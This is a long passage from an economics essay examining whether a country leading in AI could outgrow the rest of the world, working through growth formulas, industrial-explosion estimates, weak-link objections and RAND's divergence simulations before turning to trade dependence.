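To outgrow the world in the way Davidson describes, the leader has to double its output about every two years or faster, which means growing at least 41 percent a year. A country growing at 41 percent while everyone else grew at 3 percent would go from a quarter of world output to half in about three and a half years, and to 90 percent in a little over ten. Even "explosive" growth of 30 percent a year could be a little too slow, because output would double only every 2.6 years.

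### Output that buys labour

Economists often describe production with a formula such as

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

where Y is output, K is physical capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, its output rises by only 23 percent, because 2^0.3 is 1.23. Each further machine adds less, since there are fewer people to run it.

If AI and robots can do all the work, factories can produce labour too. Machines and machine workers then double together, and output doubles with them. The formula becomes

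Y = A × K

where K now includes robots and AI chips, and A is what a unit of capital produces in a year. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, then

growth rate = s × A − δ

Growth now depends on how quickly capital can produce a copy of itself and how much output people are willing to save, and no longer on population.

American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, according to Davidson and Hadshar (2025) in *The Industrial Explosion* (they print billions, but must mean trillions). That makes A, the yearly output per dollar of capital, about 0.48. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year, an economy that reinvested all its output would double in 1.6 years, and one that reinvested half would double in 3.6. To double in two years, an economy would have to reinvest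 a little over 80 percent. Today we consume about four fifths of what we produce, as Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

Cheap AI workers would make this easier. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, assume that AI software can match the efficiency of the human brain, so that the computing needed to replace one worker costs about $15,000. An economy that invested 20 percent of its output would then grow 30 percent a year without any new technology. By the same formula, it could double every two years by investing 23 percent. But the $15,000 doesn't include a robot body. If every AI worker needed one, at Binder's assumed price of $30,000, the economy would have to invest about half its output.

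Better technology would then make growth superexponential. In American data that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. The number of researchers limits research today, but machines that can do research multiply along with everything else. Doubling the machines would double production directly, and better technology would raise that doubled output by another 25 percent. Output would therefore rise 2.5-fold, and the next doubling would take less time. In their model, growth still accelerates if doubling the machines alone raises output by only a bit more than 60 percent, rather than doubling it.

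None of this implies that one country would pull away. Hanson calculated in 2001 that machine intelligence might raise growth from 4.3 percent a year to around 40 percent, almost exactly the rate the argument needs, but he doubted that any one place could pull away from the rest.

### Three loops, and who could keep them

AI could speed up its own progress by improving its software, by improving and producing chips, and by running robots and factories that build more of themselves. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) analyses these feedback loops, but it separates chip design from chip production and treats robot-built factories as part of chip production.

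The software loop has the shortest delay, because training a new model takes about three months. Davidson and colleagues think there is about a 50 percent chance that this loop could keep accelerating by itself, leaving aside regulation and conflict. Davidson's best guess is that it would fit three years of AI progress into one year, and possibly as many as ten years, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. A country or company that owned the most AI chips and the best algorithms could keep this loop to itself. That would most likely be the United States, or even a single American company.

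Chips are harder to monopolise because their supply chain runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States could not keep the feedback loop in chips to itself, though an American-led bloc perhaps could. Davidson and colleagues estimate a 65 percent chance that improvements in chip design would accelerate by themselves, and an 80 percent chance that chip production would. But even if AI did all the design work, they estimate that producing as many new chips as already exist would take about a year, and new chip factories take years to build.

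For the industrial loop, a country also needs mines, power plants, construction firms and factories that make machine tools. Many countries have these, and Davidson and colleagues expect China and Saudi Arabia to be especially willing and able to expand quickly. They also suggest that authoritarian governments might sustain higher savings rates. In the formula above, a higher savings rate directly raises growth, so a country that is behind in AI could still have the faster-growing industry.

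This is awkward for the argument, because the loop that the leader could most easily keep to itself makes no physical goods.

### How quickly could factories copy themselves?

Davidson and Hadshar expect industry to speed up before robots are ready. AI could reorganise whole firms and advise manual workers in real time through phone cameras. They guess at a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and another twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs, for a total of roughly tenfold. If a country with a quarter of world output got that gain and nobody else did, its share would rise to 77 percent. I would treat the tenfold figure with caution, since making ten times the goods would also take far more materials, energy and machines.

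Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time of robots in two ways. The manufacturing figures above imply about two years, which they shorten because AI could run factories better. They also calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did the work of six labourers, each earning $40,000 a year, would do so in five months. Keeping up that pace would require building new factories in weeks, so they lengthen this estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it again because AI would replace expensive human planning.

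Both methods give a doubling time of about a year. But the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years" for the first doublings, which would be too slow for the argument. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and this inconsistency is a good reason to treat their estimates as rough.

Binder's estimate uses more data. The US government's input-output tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables list the equipment each one uses. Binder adds the robots and chips needed to replace workers, then calculates the fastest the system could grow if it reinvested all its output. It would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

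These rates describe an economy that is already automated. When Binder models the transition from today's economy, total production takes several years to double, because there are few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation takes about four years to double, then another two to double again. A leader would therefore need to stay ahead through a slow build-out before it grew fast enough to pull far ahead of the others.

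Construction speed could also decide who benefits. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* reports that new factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. It also suggests that robot production could double every 5 to 16 months, depending on the type of robot, if demand surged as it does in a war mobilisation. But a small industry can double quickly by taking parts and workers from larger ones, which an entire economy cannot do.

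| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots, at first | About 1 year, or "a few years" |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots, eventually | Days or weeks |
| Binder | Total production early in the build-out | Several years |
| Binder | Automated economy, all output reinvested | About 1 year |
| Binder | Automated economy, half reinvested | 20 months |
| Epoch AI | Robot production in a demand surge | 5–16 months |

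The estimate of days or weeks comes partly from biology. Davidson and Hadshar argue that self-replicating machines might eventually match fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, or rats, which can do so in about six weeks. Unlike these animals, though, the machines would need chip factories to reproduce. The argument doesn't depend on growth that fast.

The argument does depend on how fast growth would accelerate. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Their figure for the economy as a whole is three. At that pace, if robots doubled every year at first, they would do so for three years, then every six months for a year and a half, then every three months for nine months. There would then be 512 times as many robots as at the start.

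But this acceleration is weaker than in Davidson's hyperbolic equation, where an economy 50 percent larger than its rival grows 50 percent faster. If output has to double three times for the growth rate to double, the larger economy grows only about 14 percent faster, for example at 40 percent a year instead of 35. So the industrial estimates are better evidence for fast growth than for a leader pulling away through size alone.

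### How much automation does an explosion take?

Growth might accelerate well before machines can do everything. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two kinds of feedback. Research in one field speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two together overcome the tendency for new ideas to get harder to find.

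*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that automating just 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough. The result depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish, and how many tasks AI performs. Hardware research matters most, because its returns have diminished more slowly than those of other research.

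"Explosive" here means that growth keeps accelerating until output becomes infinite in the formula, not that growth reaches 30 percent a year. Reaching that point could take many decades if automation barely passes the threshold. At 8 percent automation, long-run growth only doubles, which leaves it far below 41 percent a year. A more extreme simulation in Davidson and colleagues' paper fully automates software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere. Output then becomes infinite within six years, so growth would have to pass 41 percent a year, a two-year doubling time, before then.

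Both results assume that plenty of output from one task can make up for a shortage in another. This assumption is the main point of dispute with other growth economists. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that real economies have bottlenecks, but argue that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

### Tasks that stay slow

The space shuttle Challenger exploded because rubber seals became brittle in the cold, however well its other parts worked. Economists call such parts "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea to whole economies. If AI made some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

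(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is those tasks' share of GDP (a different s from the savings rate above). The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. Infinitely productive software, at 2 percent of GDP, would then raise output by less than 1 percent. Infinitely productive cognitive labour, at a third of GDP, would raise it by less than 20 percent.

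The second figure assumes that displaced office workers produce nothing elsewhere. If they all moved to physical work and did it as well as the workers already doing it, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 50 percent. That is still a small, one-off gain compared with doubling every two years, so a leader that automated only cognitive work would probably not outgrow the rest of the world.

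Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links". In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task. They therefore disagree with Davidson largely about how long the last tasks would take to automate.

If AI automated 95 percent of the economy and the output of the remaining tasks stayed fixed, the formula would give a 3.6-fold increase. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, because everyone could move to that task. Retraining would take time, and not everyone could do the work. But even a few doublings would matter a lot for this argument, since growing 27-fold relative to the rest of the world would take a country from a quarter of world output to 90 percent.

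Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might proceed. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even at the fast case's 2040 growth rate, the economy would take more than seven years to double.

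I would not put much weight on those dates. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If automation actually happened at half the rate ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Future automation also may not follow the past pattern if one system can learn most jobs at once. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent growth by 2040 because automation would come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow.

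### Benjamin Jones's review

The economist Benjamin Jones raised many of these objections in a review of Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent a year, and so might rise tenfold again, to 30 percent. Jones replied that this ratio depends on a starting rate that is poorly known. If ancient growth was close to zero, the same reasoning would make almost any future rate seem possible. Davidson agreed that this weakened his argument, but still thought the argument was a fair answer to anyone who dismissed 30 percent growth out of hand.

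Jones's main objection was that people spend a growing share of their income on whatever remains hard to produce. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. More self-driving cars would not get anyone across town faster, and might make the traffic worse. Research can also have physical delays. An AI that needed a larger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for one.

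Jones and Davidson disagreed about how much this matters. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by 50 percent. Davidson, using an elasticity of two thirds, calculated that output would quadruple. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives the same fourfold increase at that elasticity, and a 50 percent increase at about 0.37. Most of the gap therefore comes from a modest difference in the elasticity, which is uncertain.

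Jones and Davidson came closer to agreeing on how long fast growth could last. Jones thought that 30 percent growth sustained for a century was practically a singularity, but found a limited period, such as a decade, more plausible. Davidson agreed that fast growth becomes less plausible the longer it has to last. A decade would be about long enough for a leader to outgrow the rest of the world.

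The traffic example also weakens this argument less than it would weaken a forecast of living standards, because robots can build more robots even if nobody gets to work sooner. Binder therefore counts physical output and does not try to convert it into GDP, since an industrial explosion would radically change the prices used to calculate GDP. The case is stronger for rapid growth in industrial capacity than for equally rapid growth in GDP.

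### Energy, materials and regulation

Davidson and Hadshar think energy would eventually limit growth on Earth, because using much more than the planet receives from the sun would make it uninhabitably hot. They estimate that world energy use could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold before reaching that limit. The United States covers about 2 percent of Earth's surface, so its share by area would be 20 to 200 times current world energy use. That is enough for the 27-fold growth, even if American energy use rose in step with output.

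The harder problem is reaching that limit quickly, because power plants are expensive. In Binder's calculation, an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would double closer to every two years than every year, which would only just meet the requirement. Minerals look like a smaller problem, since mining makes up about 1 percent of output and even large cost increases would do little to slow overall growth. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out after the economy had grown severalfold.

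Governments could forbid much of this. Jones expected doctors, lawyers, public-sector unions and owners of existing equipment to resist being replaced. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that stopping explosive growth would generally take lasting worldwide coordination. Davidson had told Jones something similar in 2021, that if one region allowed AI and robots to automate its economy, others would probably follow, or that region would "eventually come to dominate" world output. His reply already outlined the 2025 argument, but it shows only that some region might allow rapid growth. If the country leading in AI regulated its factories heavily, another country could take the lead.

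### Where things stood in late 2026

Cognitive work has changed much more than the economy has. Binder reports that by August 2026, researchers at the frontier AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, and AI systems were producing original proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics. The companies say they plan to use their models to develop the next ones. Jones's 2021 objection that machine learning was nowhere close to taking over general cognitive work is much weaker now than it was then. But writing most of the code is only part of the research process, so it doesn't establish that the software loop is complete.

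Growth in the wider economy shows no comparable change. The IMF forecasts growth of 2.3 percent for the United States in 2026, which is close to the long-run pattern. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that American income per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines and a roughly 100-million-fold increase in desktop computing power since the early 1970s. This is good evidence against expecting any impressive technology to accelerate growth, but weaker evidence about machines that could replace nearly all labour, because none of those technologies did.

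The physical inputs are growing unevenly too. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to a figure cited by Davidson and colleagues, and that is easily fast enough for the argument. The number of robots most recently took six years to double, according to Davidson and Hadshar. Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and the Chinese firm Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, but people still build and run the factories.

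Forecasts differ widely. Jones and Tonetti summarise some economists' estimates for the coming decade, which range from less than 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. The low estimates mostly concern AI that does part of the work, so they are of little use for predicting growth in an economy that runs without workers. A doubling time of one to two years seems plausible to me for such an economy. Building it from today's factories could take longer than the leader's head start lasts.

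## When does an early lead widen by itself, and when does it close?

A leader in AI would probably need years to turn its technology into an automated economy, and its rivals would spend those years copying, investing and building. In Sytsma's RAND model, the outcome depends on three gaps between the leading and following blocs: the quality of their AI technology, how much work they use AI for (deployment), and how much hardware they have to run it.

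A follower can match the leader's models and still trail in data centres and chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. Sytsma notes in a summary of the report that efficiency gains like this do not close the gap in data centres and chips.

### The three equations

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the blocs. At a gap of 0 they are level, at 0.69 the leader has twice as much as the follower, and at 4.6 it has 100 times as much. If x is the technology gap, z the deployment gap, h the hardware gap and y the gap in income per person, the yearly rates of change are

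dx/dt = φ + λ_x × x + β × min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ × x + λ_z × z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ × y + λ_h × h

| Parameter | Meaning | Range simulated |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | What the head start adds each year to the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λ_x | How fast the technology gap shrinks (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ_z | How fast the deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
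| λ_h | How fast the hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much more deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A negative λ_x means that copying and the follower's own research close the technology gap. At −0.14, the gap would halve every five years if nothing else affected it. A positive λ_x means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up, as in an intelligence explosion. The β term represents learning by doing, in which a bloc that runs more AI gets more data and experience. This term uses the smaller of z and h because only the AI that the leader has the hardware to run counts.

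Deployment here means all the work available per person, from people and AI together. In the model, AI can completely replace human labour, and one unit of AI does between 1 and 16 times as much work as a person. The lower part of that range is easy to justify, because a machine running nonstop works 4.2 times as many hours as someone with a 40-hour week.

Income per person depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines:

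y = 0.3 × k + 0.7 × (x + z)

where k is the gap in capital per person. Suppose the leader has 1.5 times the follower's technology and twice its deployment. If investment responds immediately, the capital gap matches the other two combined and the leader's income is 3 times the follower's. If capital takes years to build, the leader starts out only 2.2 times richer.

### Four cases and two thresholds

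The speed of investment and the supply of hardware determine which of four cases applies. The leader has enough hardware when it can deploy as much AI as it wants, and hardware limits it when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap.

| | Hardware slack | Hardware binding |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | Gaps widen if λ_x > 0 or βρ > λ_x × λ_z | Gaps widen if λ_x > 0 or βμ > λ_x × (λ_h + μ) |
| Slow capital | Same condition, but income follows later | Same condition, but income follows later |

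Slow investment delays the income gap but doesn't change whether the lead eventually grows. Within the parameter ranges above, a positive λ_x always widens the gaps. If λ_x is negative, a lead can still grow through deployment or hardware.

In the deployment loop, a technology gap of x adds ρx to the deployment gap each year, while adoption by the follower removes a fraction |λ_z| of the deployment gap. The two balance when the deployment gap is ρx/|λ_z|. A deployment gap of that size adds βρx/|λ_z| to the technology gap each year, while diffusion removes |λ_x|x. The lead widens if the addition exceeds the removal, that is, if βρ > λ_x × λ_z.

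When hardware is the limiting factor, the feedback loop runs through income instead. Better technology raises the leader's income, and the leader spends some of it on hardware, which lets it run more AI and learn more from it. The same reasoning gives the second condition, βμ > λ_x × (λ_h + μ).

In Sytsma's "stable gap" example, the lead widens if hardware is slack and closes if hardware binds. All three λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. If hardware is slack, βρ is 0.08, which exceeds the 0.0225 for λ_x × λ_z. Deployment adds 0.53x to the technology gap each year, and diffusion removes only 0.15x. If hardware binds, βμ is 0.01, which is less than the 0.015 for λ_x × (λ_h + μ). Hardware limits the addition to 0.10x a year, while diffusion still removes 0.15x.

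The example gives the leader a six-month head start and sets φ, ξ and ψ to 0.5, so each logarithmic gap reaches about 0.25 and the leader is about 28 percent ahead on everything. Its deployment gap would then grow by 0.06 a year, while its hardware gap would shrink by 0.01. Hardware therefore soon becomes the limiting factor, which puts the leader in the stable case. The lead still closes, but so slowly that the logarithmic gap takes about 32 years to halve. Sytsma calls the gap stable because it neither explodes nor disappears within the 20-year simulation.

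With everything else the same, a small rise in μ, from 0.05 to 0.065, would make the lead in this example widen. Sytsma's range for μ is meant to represent spending between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, or about 2 percent of American GDP. By Sytsma's mapping, current spending is well short of the tipping point in this example. The mapping is loose, though, because μ measures how strongly a difference in income affects the growth of a difference in hardware, which we can't infer from a country's spending.

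Sytsma's other examples fall more clearly on one side:

| Example | Added to the technology gap each year, hardware slack | The same, hardware binding | Removed by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.02x | 0.002x | 0.25x |
| Stable gap | 0.53x | 0.10x | 0.15x |
| Development flywheel | 4.05x | 0.90x | 0.20x |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.10x | Grows without limit | Nothing |

In the flywheel example, technology spreads quickly and AI is only as productive as people, but the lead still explodes because deployment and technology improve each other so strongly. In the intelligence explosion example, technology also adds 0.10x to its own gap each year. In the scaling wall example, further progress is hard and all the feedbacks are weak, so the leader soon loses its advantage.

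### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Sytsma ran 500 simulations for each combination of four head starts and two investment speeds, choosing the other parameters at random from their ranges. In 844 of the 4,000 runs, or 21 percent, the blocs moved back towards equality. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 2,024 runs, or 51 percent. In the remaining 1,132 runs, the lead was growing but had not reached 100-fold.

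Of the 2,024 extreme cases, 1,942 (96 percent) had self-reinforcing technology, 80 came from reinvestment in hardware, and two came from the deployment loop alone. The deployment loop rarely produces an extreme case alone because a leader that deploys AI quickly tends to run out of hardware, after which its growth depends on reinvestment. Sytsma puts every extreme run with a positive λ_x in the self-reinforcing technology category, even if deployment and hardware contributed heavily to the result, so the 96 percent share doesn't mean that technology alone produced those cases.

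A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but had little effect on how often the lead closed:

| Head start | Lead closes | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In the equations, the thresholds don't depend on the length of the head start, so if a three-month lead would close, a two-year lead would too. The head start determines the size of the gap when the other forces start to act. A 24-month head start makes the initial logarithmic gap about eight times as large as a 3-month one does. If the gap then grows at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year, the leader reaches any given advantage about seven years sooner.

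A gap can widen extremely fast, because in the model the logarithm of the ratio between the blocs grows exponentially. Each time that logarithm doubles, the ratio is squared. With λ_x at 0.5 and no other feedback, a leader that began 1.28 times ahead would be 1.65 times ahead after 1.4 years, 2.7 times after 2.8 years, 7.4 times after 4.2 years and 55 times after 5.5 years. Its technology would by then be improving 200 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. By comparison, estimates from industrial data suggest that early automated production could double an economy every year at most, or about 69 percent a year on the same continuous scale.

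The model therefore has no physical speed limit. Adding one would delay the fastest runs but might not prevent a 100-fold gap, because a leader could open that gap in 20 years with an average growth advantage of only 23 percentage points a year.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

The 50 percent figure for extreme dominance comes mostly from the range Sytsma chose for λ_x, so it is not an estimate of how likely that outcome is. Sytsma drew λ_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of draws are above zero, which guarantees divergence before the simulation starts.

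About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs probably had a positive λ_x, and 1,942 of those, or 78 percent, reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 did, or about 5 percent. Someone who accepted all the other ranges but gave self-reinforcing technology (a positive λ_x) a 20 percent chance would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 20 percent. If they gave self-reinforcing technology a 5 percent chance, their estimate for the gap would be 9 percent.

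The upper limit of 0.50 for λ_x also comes from a calculation that doesn't match how the model uses it. Sytsma starts from recent software progress, which is equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, or 1.4 logarithmic points a year. Sytsma then assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of the progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives diffusion. The result is an extra 0.53 points a year. But the model multiplies λ_x by the existing gap, so λ_x equals the extra points a year only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good. The model understates this gain for smaller leads and overstates it for larger ones.

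Even a 0.53-point advantage would produce technology 100 times better in about nine years if it held steady. A leader could therefore still be dangerous under the corrected calculation, but the outcome would depend on how long the advantage lasted rather than on whether λ_x was above or below zero.

The ranges for β and ρ matter when technology does not reinforce itself. Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent for either and draws both from 0 to 1. At the midpoint of 0.5, a leader with twice the follower's deployment would, from learning alone, gain about 40 percent on the follower in technology every year, which seems high for an average assumption. If hardware were slack and λ_x negative, only about 14 percent of draws from Sytsma's ranges would converge. Drawing β and ρ from 0 to 0.1 instead would raise that share to more than 80 percent.

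In Sytsma's robustness checks, lowering capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changes the share of divergent runs by less than one percentage point, and moving the values in each example up or down by 20 percent almost never changes its outcome. These checks show that the results do not depend on exact numbers within the chosen ranges, but they can't show whether the ranges are right.

Sytsma counts every run with a widening lead as a decisive economic advantage, including those that never approach a 100-fold gap. In these milder runs the leader is on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years, which takes a growth gap of about 1.3 percentage points a year, close to Britain's between 1820 and 1870. (The 1.3 must be a typical value rather than an arithmetic mean, because lowering the threshold to 50-fold adds about 40 runs, which alone would push the mean above 2.) Such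 a leader has an advantage, but it is hard to see why the follower could no longer restore the balance.

### Catch-up that strengthens with the gap

A follower that is far behind has more to copy. The RAND model leaves this out, because λ_x stays the same whether the leader is 10 percent ahead or 100 times ahead. Sytsma acknowledges that followers might catch up faster as the gap grows, which would make divergence less common and turn unlimited gaps into "very large, but finite" ones.

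How large the gap gets depends on how much catch-up strengthens as it widens. Suppose technology reinforces itself at a rate of 0.10 when the blocs are nearly level, and this rate falls by 0.05 for every point the gap widens, measured in natural logs. The gap then stops growing at 2, when the leader is 7.4 times ahead and might dominate a market. If the rate falls by only 0.02 per point, the gap stops growing at 5, when the leader is 148 times ahead and could dominate the world economy.

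Other models also include this kind of catch-up. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), the technology of a country that imports its AI improves in proportion to its distance from the world frontier. If the frontier grows at a steady rate g and the country closes a fraction c of the distance each year, the frontier's technology level settles at 1 + g/c times the country's. With a frontier that doubles every two years and a follower that closes 15 percent of the distance a year, this ratio is 3.3. If the frontier doubled every three months, it would be about 20. Proportional catch-up therefore stops the ratio from growing indefinitely at any steady growth rate, though a fast enough leader could still be far ahead.

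The follower may also have its own intelligence explosion. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI progress and international restraint, the follower starts six months behind and gains both from its own research and from ideas that spread from the leader. Its research speeds up as its AI improves, just as the leader's does. In RAND's terms, λ_x is therefore positive only if the leader's gains from AI that improves AI outweigh both the follower's gains and diffusion.

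### What else the model leaves out

In RAND's model, the leader starts level or ahead in technology, deployment and hardware, because φ, ξ and ψ are never negative. The United States and China may not fit that description. Brookings reports that American companies are far ahead in spending on AI infrastructure, while China concentrates more on efficient models and on getting industry to use AI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that survey results conflict on which country uses AI more, so even the deployment gap is uncertain.

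When one bloc has better technology and the other has deployed more AI, the one with more AI can eventually lead in both. In the equations, with the stable-gap values and slack hardware, this happens if the first bloc's technology is 28 percent better and the second bloc's lead in deployment is above roughly 42 percent. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) found something similar in a simulation of the United States and China. The United States kept its lead in output as long as AI was a tool that helped people. When AI worked independently, growth depended more on the number and ability of AI agents, and this was where China had the most potential to catch up.

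Sytsma discusses several other simplifications in the appendices. The model has one kind of good, fixed savings rates, and AI that reliably does what its operators want. It has no explicit trade between the blocs apart from capital flows. It also has no migration to the richer bloc, though such migration could increase the leader's advantage.

One appendix drops the assumption that AI can fully replace people. It concludes that imperfect substitution changes how quickly deployment raises income, but does not necessarily prevent divergence. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labour is 2. When AI does as much work as people, 10 percent more AI adds about 5 percent to effective labour. When AI does 100 times as much, the same increase adds about 9 percent, so imperfect substitution barely weakens the effect of adding AI.

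This reply works only if the elasticity is above 1. Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3 for how easily one task replaces another. At that value, 10 percent more AI would add almost nothing once AI was abundant, because people would be the bottleneck. The appendix therefore doesn't answer the weak-links objection.

Leaving out politics could matter even more. The basic simulations have no government that reacts to falling behind, although Sytsma separately tests what a follower could do once the leader is five times richer. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Cooperation would give the highest growth, but in the single-round version both choose sabotage. Sabotage would break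 the assumption that the two economies simply grow side by side.

### Other models of divergence

In other economic models, the size of the gap depends mainly on the assumptions about what AI can do. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) puts the expected productivity gains from AI into the IMF's model of the world economy. In its optimistic scenario, AI raises American output by 5.6 percent over a decade and world output by nearly 4 percent. Low-income countries gain 2.7 percent, according to figures from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. If poorer countries have limited access to AI, the American gain is more than three times theirs.

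These differences are much smaller than RAND's. They imply a growth gap of about 0.2 percentage points a year between the United States and the rest of the world, which would raise the American share of the world economy from 25 percent to about 25.4 percent. The share could rise even less at market exchange rates, because AI would make services such as education and health care cheaper in the United States, which might weaken the dollar.

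Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, found a much larger gap by changing the role of AI. By 2045, economies where AI agents made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce would be growing at least 25 percentage points a year faster than economies that used AI only as a tool. Partial automation brought much smaller gains. Sustained for 20 years, a 25-point advantage would fall just short of RAND's 100-fold benchmark. But the study compares two ways of using AI, so one country would gain that advantage over another only if its rival kept using AI as a tool for decades.

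Divergence can also happen without any lead in technology. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, model a rich region and a poor one in which robots (which include AI software) suddenly become twice as productive in both regions at the same time. The rich region starts with 15 times the income per person, and robots earn 4 percent of its income.

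The rich region gains more because its workers are expensive. The ratio of robots per worker between the two regions is

(wage ratio)^σ

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between robots and labour. If wages are ten times higher in the rich region, it uses ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1, and 1,000 times as many when σ is 3. At a σ of 1, robots earn the same share of income everywhere and output rises by the same percentage in both regions. At higher values, robots matter more to the rich economy from the start, so making them more productive helps it more.

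Alonso and colleagues estimate that σ might lie between 1.5 and 3, partly because countries with higher wages had many more industrial robots per worker in 2010. They treat this as suggestive evidence, since wages and robots can affect each other. China has also become a major user of robots despite its lower wages, and it was the main reason middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from 5 percent in 2010 to 24 percent in 2016.

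Investment can widen the gap further. When σ is 3, savings flow from the poor region to the rich one to finance robots there, and the poor region's output falls for a time. Its residents later earn income from the robots they own abroad, so their consumption can rise even as their region's share of world output falls. Closing the border to capital protects the poor region's output, but its residents lose nearly all of their long-run gain in consumption.

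In this model the output gap eventually stops widening, because robot productivity doubles once and then stays constant. The poor region represents low-income countries, which produce only a small part of world output, so leaving them behind would not give a leader a majority of world output. But the result undermines the idea that sharing technology is enough to keep countries level, because a country where labour is expensive has more reason to build robots, even if the robots are identical everywhere.

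Trade can make the poor region permanently worse off. Alonso and colleagues extend the model to two goods, one of which relies more on unskilled workers, and assume that robots replace those workers more easily than skilled ones. The poor region specialises in the good that relies more on unskilled workers. Better robots lower the price of that good, and the region's output can end up below where it started.

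## Does dependence on trade stop one country from pulling away?

No country makes everything its economy needs to grow. A leader in AI would have to buy chipmaking machines, minerals and many other goods from abroad. Its suppliers could refuse to sell, raise their prices, or grow along with it.

### Hanson's case against self-sufficiency

In "Dreams of Autarky", Hanson accepted that growth might speed up a great deal, but he objected to the idea that one place could speed up alone. By his figures, growth had sped up before, with the world economy doubling every 200,000 years before farming, every thousand years before industry, and every 15 years or so in the twentieth century.

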